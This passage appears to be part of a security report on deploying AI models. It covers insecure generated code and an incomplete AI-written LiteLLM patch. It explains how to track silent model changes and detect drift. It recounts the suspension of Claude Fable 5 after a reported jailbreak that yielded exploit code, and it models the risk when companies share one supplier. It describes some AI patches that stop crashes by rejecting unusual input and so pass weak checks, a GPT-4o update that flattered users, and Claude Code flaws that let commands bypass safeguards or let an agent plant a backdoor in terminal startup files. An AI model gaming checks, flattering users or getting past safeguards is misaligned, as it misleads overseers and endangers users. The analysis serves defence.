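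A general reminder also leaves the model to work out what secure code requires. There is better evidence for giving it a secure function to use. In the tasks on loading data, the Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and 80% of working programs were insecure, mostly because they used it. The one in five that called the safe loader were all secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working program was insecure.

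Signature checking follows the same pattern. About 73% of working Go programs and 71% of C programs accepted signatures they should have rejected, compared with 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name the algorithm. This is a comparison between languages, so other differences between them could contribute. Still, a company that puts its own safe functions in the prompt is relying on models to reuse what they are given, which they demonstrably do.

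Providers could instead train models to write secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest SafeCoder, a method they say improves security while preserving functionality. But *CWEval* found that a model trained this way produced much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did.

### The LiteLLM patch

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and the models it uses. It stores the company's keys for every provider, and according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, it has 97 million downloads a month.

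Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes the flaw in two LiteLLM functions that let users test a tool server before saving it. The functions accepted a full configuration, including the command that starts the server, and ran that command on the gateway's machine. They checked that the caller had a valid key but not what the caller was allowed to do, so anyone with a low-privilege key could run any command on the machine that held all the other keys. Version 1.83.7 restricted the functions to administrators.

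Researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, reviewed LiteLLM's security update and found that they could still exploit the vulnerability. The Swedish trade site etn.se reports that they bypassed the patch in less than a second and that the version history showed AI was used in writing it. According to TrendAI, the patch failed because language models tend to start from common, well-documented fixes for a type of flaw, which can stop one attack but leave the underlying weakness open.

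The LiteLLM patch was therefore an incomplete fix. It is harder to tell whether AI was the cause, since people also write patches that miss variants. The account doesn't include the model's name or how much a person checked or changed its work, so this case isn't evidence that newer models write better or worse patches.

TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations that anyone could reach over the internet. About 2,900 of them (65%) ran a version older than the patched one, and etn.se reports that even updated installations weren't fully protected. The count doesn't show how many an attacker could have taken over, because the original attack needed a valid key. An attacker doesn't need the key if a second flaw, in a web framework that LiteLLM uses, is also unpatched.

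There is evidence of real attacks, unlike with the Copilot and ChatGPT leaks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026 and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. TrendAI's decoy systems recorded attempts to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a separate 90-day decoy operation recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM, though not necessarily through this flaw. None of these sources covers how often attackers bypassed the patch itself.

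### How often AI patches fall short

Larger tests suggest that the LiteLLM patch was not an isolated case. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the program from crashing, then ran the tests that the project's maintainers had written for their own fix. Patches from the newest of three generations of Claude stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61%.

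For one PHP bug, a patch written in the style of an AI agent returned an error whenever the input looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke requests that PHP is supposed to handle, and existing tests didn't catch the problem. The 61% may be slightly too low, because the benchmark marked at least one correct fix as a failure.

The password-manager company 1Password got worse results on complex, novel vulnerabilities. In its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of the models' patches removed the flaw without causing another security problem or an unwanted change. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The test was hard because the models received a mixture of correct and incorrect information about each flaw, but real bug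 reports can also be wrong.

### Can review and scanning catch the flaws?

A company that doesn't trust generated code can have programmers review every change and a scanner check the result, as it would for a new employee's code. These checks can work well for weaknesses the company knows to expect. For example, log injection appears in nearly every model's code, and the repair is to remove line breaks from logged text. One shared logging function can do this for the whole company, and reviewers can reject code that doesn't use it.

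Scanners alone are less reliable. Most check source code for known insecure patterns without running it, so they miss flaws that match no pattern. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%. Another detector found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled, so results depend heavily on the tool. Both results come from older code and tools.

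The CodeQL result also shows that human review can work, at least when reviewers know which weakness to look for. Everyday reviewers don't know this in advance. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Those developers may misjudge which code needs further review.

AI-based scanners can find more possible vulnerabilities but leave people with many to sort through. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 open-source repositories of tool servers for AI agents. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities their AI identified were exploitable. A small team that gets hundreds of such warnings may start to ignore them. *Are LLM Patches Secure* found that patches were more likely to be vulnerable when the model changed many files and lines, so a team could review those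 patches first.

Upgrades make review harder because reviewers learn which flaws to expect from the old model. A team that used GPT-4o for C code might have learned to check for integer overflow and had little reason to look for out-of-bounds reads. After moving to GPT-4.1, it would have needed to do the reverse. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* recommends treating an upgrade as a security-relevant change for this reason. Veracode sells scanners and benefits from this advice, but the results of both 2026 studies support it.

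## Tracking which model version is running

Veracode advises companies to treat an upgrade as a security-relevant change, but a company can do this only if it knows an upgrade has happened. Watching the model's name is not enough, because the model can change while its name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI was running two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol. A year earlier, faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse for weeks without a new version of any model.

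### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. On 6 August it released a second version, tuned for everyday conversation, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the new version runs only in ordinary chats, while ChatGPT's separate Work mode and the coding agent Codex kept the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement to the system card, distinguishes the two versions only by month, as July and August.

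The same split affected companies that call OpenAI's models from their own software. On 6 August OpenAI also pointed its chat-latest alias to the new ChatGPT model, while recommending gpt-5.6-sol for production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a reference page for developers, lists a single, undated snapshot under that name.

| Where the company uses the model | Name in its inventory | Version after 6 August |
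|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats on Plus or Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | August |
| ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 Sol | July |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | July |
| Own software calling gpt-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly July |
| Own software calling chat-latest | chat-latest | August |

OpenAI doesn't state outright which version gpt-5.6-sol runs, but it does say that the August models don't replace the earlier ones.

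Many companies keep an inventory of their AI products and the model behind each. Such an inventory would have listed the same model for chat, Work and Codex, and its chat-latest entry would have looked the same on 7 August as on 5 August. If an employee reported that ChatGPT had followed a hidden instruction in a shared document, a security team relying on the inventory might test the document on gpt-5.6-sol, the July model. If the attack failed, the team might dismiss a correct report.

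The two versions performed similarly in the tests that OpenAI published for both. On a set of cybersecurity requests from real use, where a higher score means safer answers, the July version scored 0.981 and the August version 0.999. On synthetic requests, the July version scored 0.998 and the August version 0.982. Both resisted every known injection in the connector test. But OpenAI published no August score for the stronger attacks through search and function calling, and Gray Swan's figures for Sol date from July. A company that applied those July results to the model in its chat window would have been relying on tests of a different model.

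The change was larger for anyone who used chat-latest, because the alias moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to the August version of Sol. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant regression. OpenAI did not see a similar rise in bad responses in trials with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The regression is unrelated to data theft, but a company with a public chatbot on that alias would have wanted to know about it before customers noticed.

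A more useful inventory would record the product and plan, the exact name that the software sends, and the date when the provider last announced a change. A developer can easily automate part of this by sending an alias to Anthropic's *Get a Model* function, which returns the identifier the alias currently points to. A lookup like this wouldn't have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two versions had no separate identifiers, so someone would have had to read the announcement.

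Sometimes the product also determines which model a user gets. In October 2026, OpenAI warned in *Versjonsmerknader*, the Norwegian edition of its release notes, that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. In Enterprise workspaces, access to Terra depends on each member's permissions, so two colleagues using the same product may have different models available.

### What a fixed name covers

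OpenAI's own pages can blur the difference between a snapshot and an alias. *Chat Latest* lists only chat-latest under available snapshots and aliases, although OpenAI says on the same page that it will regularly update the underlying model. A developer who read only the list could easily mistake the alias for a snapshot. Buying through a reseller can add a second alias. OpenRouter's *GPT Chat Latest* is an alias for OpenAI's alias, which OpenRouter describes as "stable", even though the model behind that name changes whenever OpenAI updates it.

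Aliases can also switch to a new model version quickly. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. A company that used an alias and needed two weeks to test a model would have been running the new version before it finished testing.

Calling a snapshot prevents this, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model. In February 2026, OpenAI reworked the software that serves GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster without changing its name or weights. The change doesn't appear to have caused a security problem.

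A change to OpenAI's prompt cache that year is more relevant to security. A prompt cache holds text that a model has already processed, so that the provider needn't process it again. OpenAI had kept this text only in memory, but on 29 May it set the default retention to 24 hours for customers without a zero-retention arrangement. A law firm that had promised its clients a shorter retention period might have broken that promise without changing anything, and its inventory would still have shown the same model.

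The system prompt is also separate from the snapshot. A company that writes its own prompt can store each version alongside its code. OpenAI has pushed customers towards this by announcing that it will end its reusable prompt objects, which kept prompts on its servers, and telling customers to move the text into their own applications.

### How long a version lasts

The terms for retiring a snapshot vary by provider and by the type of model.

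| Model | Usual term | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months' notice | Faster for safety or compliance |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months' notice | Faster for safety or compliance |
| OpenAI, previews | Notice can be as short as 2 weeks | – |
| Models inside ChatGPT | 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 in 2026 | – |
| Generally available models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Retirement 18 months after launch, with no new customers after 12 | Emergency retirement for security or compliance |

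The Azure terms are more generous than in 2025, when Microsoft guaranteed a generally available model for only a year from launch, with at least 60 days' notice of its retirement. The *Claude Opus 4.6* page on an independent tracking site gives the model's earliest retirement date as 5 February 2027, a year after its release.

Customers may get less notice than the standard terms suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two models in Promptfoo's case, on 14 January 2027. That three months' notice is half its minimum for generally available models. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have introduced the longer minimum later or may put these older models in another category. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both, so a company still on GPT-4.1 has three months to test a model several generations newer. Any version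 the company fine-tuned will shut down on the same day.

After a model is retired, OpenAI rejects requests to it and Azure returns errors. This disrupts services such as customer support, but it is better for security than a silent upgrade because nobody can miss it. Developers can look up shutdown dates in OpenAI's list of models, which has an optional field for them. Some can also buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it closes to everyone else.

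### The same model under another company's name

Companies often get a model through a cloud reseller or inside another vendor's software, where it may have a different name. Claude Opus 4.6 is claude-opus-4-6 on Anthropic's own interface and on Google Cloud. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists it as anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. AWS's *Available models* says that customers of a second Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS, should use Anthropic's names unchanged. An inventory that matches names exactly would count one model as two. When someone publishes a flaw in Opus 4.6, a search for Anthropic's name for the model might miss Bedrock teams that recorded only the version number in their own format.

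Customers of a finished product depend on the vendor to disclose which model it runs. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, is fairly open. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models its customers can use, gives the model's July release date, and says that OpenAI hosts it. It doesn't give a dated snapshot, but OpenAI doesn't offer one for this model. The release date doesn't show when OpenAI or Box last changed the filters or the system prompt.

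Other vendors may disclose less. If a payroll service advertises only "AI-powered search", its customer can't tell whether a published weakness affects the service, or whether last month's penetration test covered the model that staff use today. The practical remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to name the model and its host and to give notice before changing either. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still ask which model and host the vendor uses and record the answer with the date.

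### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users although Anthropic hadn't released new versions of the affected models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three separate faults in how the company served the models.

| Fault | Models and dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing software sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
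| A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| New code set off a compiler bug that could discard the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not given |

In the first fault, ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model process a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then sent far more requests to those servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because if their first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go there too.

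The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors into code.

The third bug's history is much like that of a regressed vulnerability. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, the software could again drop the most probable token.

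Anthropic reports no security harm from any of these quality faults. A provider's change to its servers could weaken a safeguard in the same way, for example by making a model refuse suspicious instructions less consistently, though nobody has shown that this happened to Claude.

The model's name did not help customers work out what was wrong. At the time, Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms and do not change". That may have been true of the weights, but the service differed widely between platforms. At the peak, one in six Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own interface went to the wrong server, compared with about one in 550 on Bedrock and fewer than one in 250,000 on Google Cloud. The other two faults didn't affect the resellers. A company that tested on Bedrock but ran its product on Anthropic's interface could have seen much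 worse results in use than in testing.

Anthropic's own checks missed the faults too. The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on a small group first, but Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so average scores hardly moved. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its incident record for customers, that it had found the root causes. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

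In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model itself. The version that ChatGPT users received by 25 April flattered them and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT again showed the same model name throughout. OpenAI said its offline tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Software that called one of the dated 2024 snapshots, which OpenAI is only now retiring, could avoid the update.

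### How an outsider can detect a change

The simplest method is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. This costs little, but models choose tokens partly at random, so even an unchanged model's answers will vary. Scoring the answers helps only if the score measures the right thing. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop was due to formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The change was real and could break a customer's software, but it didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Those versions are now obsolete, and testing methods have improved since.

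*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what a provider runs, explains that the test scores two answers by how often they have the same character or token in the same position. The tester then calculates

difference = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

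If answers match in 60% of positions within each set but only 50% between the two sets, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The difference should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the difference each time.

The test had a median chance of 77% of detecting various alterations to a model when it used about ten answers per prompt, so a tester with 25 prompts would need 250 answers from each version. *Model Equality Testing* also reports a trial on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published. The software is free and needs only answers from the provider, so it also works on GPT or Claude. But customers can't run their own copies of those models for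 comparison, so they have to save answers in advance, and the test can detect only changes made after they saved them.

A second method, the rank-based uniformity test, requires a local copy of the model. *DiFR* describes a tester who collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by how probable it is according to the copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across prompts. The test suits a company that buys access to an open-weight model and suspects that the host is running a cheaper version, but it can't be used to check Claude, which customers can't run locally.

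Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the reply alone. If the probability that a reply begins with "Hello" falls from 62% to 60%, log probabilities show the shift directly, apart from some noise in the calculation. Someone who saw only the replies would need about 9,300 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. In laboratory tests, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) consistently detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, using a one-token prompt and a one-token reply. However, many services don't return log probabilities.

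Chauvin has since worked on a way round this. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the tokens in the reply, but choose prompts for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If g is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two and T is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, the first token wins with probability

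1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

When the gap is zero, the model picks the first token 50% of the time. With T at 0.01, a shift of 0.02 in the gap raises this to 88%, which a few dozen short replies would reveal. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same shift would have no visible effect, because the model picks the first token almost every time either way. Chauvin and colleagues easily found prompts with a gap near zero for most of the services they tested, though not all. They report results as good as those of the best methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

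All of these tests can miss a change that affects only some requests. When the first Claude fault affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and a single answer from one wouldn't have stood out among the hundred. Users also tended to stay on the same server, so a tester who started on a good one would probably have missed the fault.

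Changes to the safeguard layer are also hard to detect with one-word greetings. A greeting wouldn't trigger a filter that blocks planted instructions, so the provider could weaken the filter without affecting the test results. To detect such a change, a company has to include prompts that should trigger the filter.

Frequent testing also brings false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, daily tests of an unchanged model would produce about 18 a year, so a company would need a stricter threshold or a second, confirming test. Even a genuine alarm shows only that the answers have changed. A faster server, a better model or a weakened defence might each set it off, and the company would need its own attack tests to tell them apart. Most companies will catch more by reading the provider's changelog every week than by using any of these methods. The tests are worth the trouble where an undisclosed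 change could do serious harm, or where a company has reason to doubt a reseller.

### The case for pinning and the case against

A test result applies to the version the company tested. If an alias moves to a new version the next day, the company has a report on a model it no longer uses. This is the best argument for pinning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have advised customers to avoid aliases that move in production. Pinning also gives the company a version to return to if the new one proves worse, as long as the old one is still available.

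But a pinned company also misses improvements. Anthropic releases each updated model under a new name, so a customer who keeps the old one never receives repairs to the model itself, though improvements to the provider's filters can still reach them. A company that stayed on Claude Opus 4.8 after Opus 5 came out kept the higher of the two injection rates, whereas staying on Opus 4.7 a few months earlier had avoided a decline. Customers could not have predicted either result from the version numbers.

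The risk of delaying updates is clearest in software that developers install themselves. CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that Backslash Security reviewed the update logs for Claude Code and found more than 30 security-relevant fixes that Anthropic had made between April and early June 2026 without publicising them. One flaw let a command to delete an entire codebase bypass the program's safeguards if the command contained an extra backslash. Another leaked login credentials, and a third allowed an agent to plant a backdoor in files that run whenever a developer opens a terminal.

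Anthropic had fixed every flaw in the review, and anyone with automatic updates had the fixes. But CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading, because new releases can be unstable. Some companies must vet each version first, and others work in regulated environments where versions are frozen. Claude Code went through 16 versions in the first half of June, so a company that waited a week would have been about seven versions behind. If the fixes were spread evenly, it would have been missing about three fixes at any time. The article doesn't cover how many companies were running old versions or whether anyone attacked them.

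Colleagues told Yossi Pik, co-founder of the security vendor Backslash, that every software company patches this way. He replied that the pace of the releases made this case different. His reply is reasonable, because a monthly review can't keep up with daily releases. Backslash also credits Anthropic with patching quickly and documenting more than anyone else. Without those detailed logs, nobody outside Anthropic could have counted the fixes.

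CyberScoop treats these as model updates, but they are updates to Claude Code, a program on the developer's computer that calls a model on Anthropic's servers. A company can pin the model and still let the program update itself, which seems the better policy for most. A new model may behave differently in ways that only testing will reveal, while an old program has specific security flaws that an attacker can look up in the update log. The program also supplies the system prompt and the rules for using tools, so an update can change how a pinned model behaves, and each one makes the company's last test a little less reliable. Companies therefore have reason to rerun their tests more often, but this is a weak reason to delay the fix for a known credential leak by a week.

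## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and dependence on shared suppliers

A company that pins a model version can still lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer because the US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter. No published account describes the flaw as a regression, and nobody has claimed that Anthropic had fixed it in an earlier model. But all customers lost the model on the same evening, whether or not the flaw mattered to their own products.

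### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking tasks.

In IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that makes a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

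The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's same-day *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report in The Straits Times).

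The order did not formally restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

News agencies that saw the letter describe its reasoning differently. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick described a general danger without giving particular evidence. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details.

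Anthropic later identified the evidence as a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, based on the information it had received by then, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. The exploit code makes the finding somewhat more serious than that statement suggested.

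Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But they come from the company whose product was off the market, and the government hasn't published its own assessment. In August, the safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it an "alleged" jailbreak in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

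The legal basis was also in doubt. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to one expert, the department had never used before. Other experts told Reuters that export rules don't cover remote access, which is how customers use a hosted model. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. No court ruled on whether the order was legal before the government withdrew it.

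There is little evidence for some widely repeated details. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report about a chief executive's call to the Treasury Secretary. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that companies besides Amazon gave warnings, and that officials worried about a Mythos partner with links to China.

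| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The government ordered a licence for foreign nationals' access | Established: two news agencies saw the letter |
| Anthropic switched off both models for everyone | Established: Anthropic announced it |
| A jailbreak report led to the order | Anthropic's account, consistent with press reports |
| Other models could do the same tasks | Anthropic's own tests |
| An Amazon phone call set the order in motion | Press report |
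| The government had approved the launch beforehand | One unnamed person close to Anthropic, quoted by Reuters |
| Someone used the jailbreak to cause harm | No published evidence |

### The terms of return

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 named US institutions, including their foreign employees. Semafor reports that his letter did not mention Fable 5, so ordinary customers still did not know when it would return.

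Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the conditions from his letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Companies that build on Fable 5 could therefore lose access to it again.

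The order was in force for 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after it ended, and *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days. Companies that bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

The model also returned with a new classifier, trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extremely strong. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

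A company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and resumed on 2 July would therefore have found a different service under the same model name. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reran its coding tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 and refactoring from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind attributed the drops to requests falling back to Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified the scores, and that explanation is probably incomplete, because fallback alone could have lowered the debugging score to 25.9 only if Opus 4.8 itself scored that low. Some of the drop may come from the test counting blocked requests as failures.

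Subscribers did not get settled terms until nearly three weeks after the government's order ended. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in paid plans only until 7 July, then extended the date more than once. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the model a regular part of its more expensive plans around 20 July and attributed the changes to unexpectedly high demand.

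### What customers did without the model

Anthropic's notice gave developers no time to prepare. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from a company's own software would fail, and Anthropic advised developers to move to its other models.

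An employee using the Claude app could continue with a weaker model, but an agent that called Fable 5 by name stopped until someone changed its code or a prepared fallback took over. The State of AI reports that Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at the same time. A company with contracts for two of these services therefore lost access to the model through both.

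No one has published a count of how many companies fell back to another model, stopped work or moved to another supplier, or a measured estimate of the cost. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. That is plausible, since few companies can move an important process to a new model in three days. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done far more damage.

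Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that OpenAI was "winning users simply due to the uncertainty" around access to Fable. He was writing alongside an announcement in which OpenAI reported 6 million active users and removed a usage limit. Some of those users may have come for the limits or for GPT-5.6, which had gone on general release three days before he wrote, and he gives no figures showing how many came for each reason.

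Falling back to Opus 4.8 also changed companies' exposure to attack, since that model had resisted jailbreaks less well than Fable 5 in Franco's tests. Gartner advised companies to decide which models were acceptable for each task instead of relying on Anthropic's automatic fallback, and to pause any task for which different safety behaviour was unacceptable. This is good advice, but a company can follow it at short notice only if it has already tested the alternatives.

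Outside the United States, the suspension became a political question. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said it had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American companies would have kept access to Fable 5 but would have had to bar their foreign staff from using it.

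### When many companies fail together

A calculation shows why a shared cause matters. Suppose 100 companies each have a 2% chance of a serious AI failure in any month. If their failures are independent, an average of two companies fail each month. The chance that none fail in a given month is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and seven or more fail in the same month only about once in twenty years.

Now suppose that all 100 companies depend on one model and fail only when it has a fault, which has a 2% chance of happening each month. The average is still two failures a month, but all 100 companies fail together about once every four years and none fail in between.

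| Cause of failure | Average number failing per month | Months when none fail | Months when all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own, independent | 2 | 13% | Practically none |
| One shared cause | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| Half of each company's risk its own, half shared | 2 | 36% | 1% |

The third row is closest to real life, because companies share a supplier and also make their own mistakes. The three rows look identical to a single company, because its own chance of failure is 2% in each. Past experience is also a poor guide to the second row. Three years without a failure would happen almost half the time (0.98³⁶, or 48%), so a company can't conclude from them that its supplier is very safe.

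The difference is clearest to those who deal with all the failures, such as insurers, regulators and firms that investigate break-ins. An insurer that can comfortably pay two claims a month might not survive 100 at once. The companies are also worse off when they fail together, because they compete for the same help. Anthropic struggled to meet demand for Fable 5 in July, so a rival could plausibly run short of capacity if a large share of Anthropic's customers switched to it in one evening.

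### How much a second supplier helps

A company can protect itself against an outage by arranging a second supplier. If each service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the outages are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Part of that downtime may have a common cause, such as a cloud region that both suppliers use. If p is the share of time each service is down and s is the fraction of its downtime that has a common cause, then

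time both are down ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

| Fraction of downtime with a common cause | Time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Half | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

If two suppliers share half their downtime, adding the second cuts the hours without service from 88 to 44. That may still be worth paying for, but 44 hours is about fifty times the downtime expected if the suppliers failed independently. Even if they share only a tenth, the joint outage is eleven times longer than it would be with independent failures. A company therefore learns more by asking what its two suppliers have in common than by comparing their advertised reliability.

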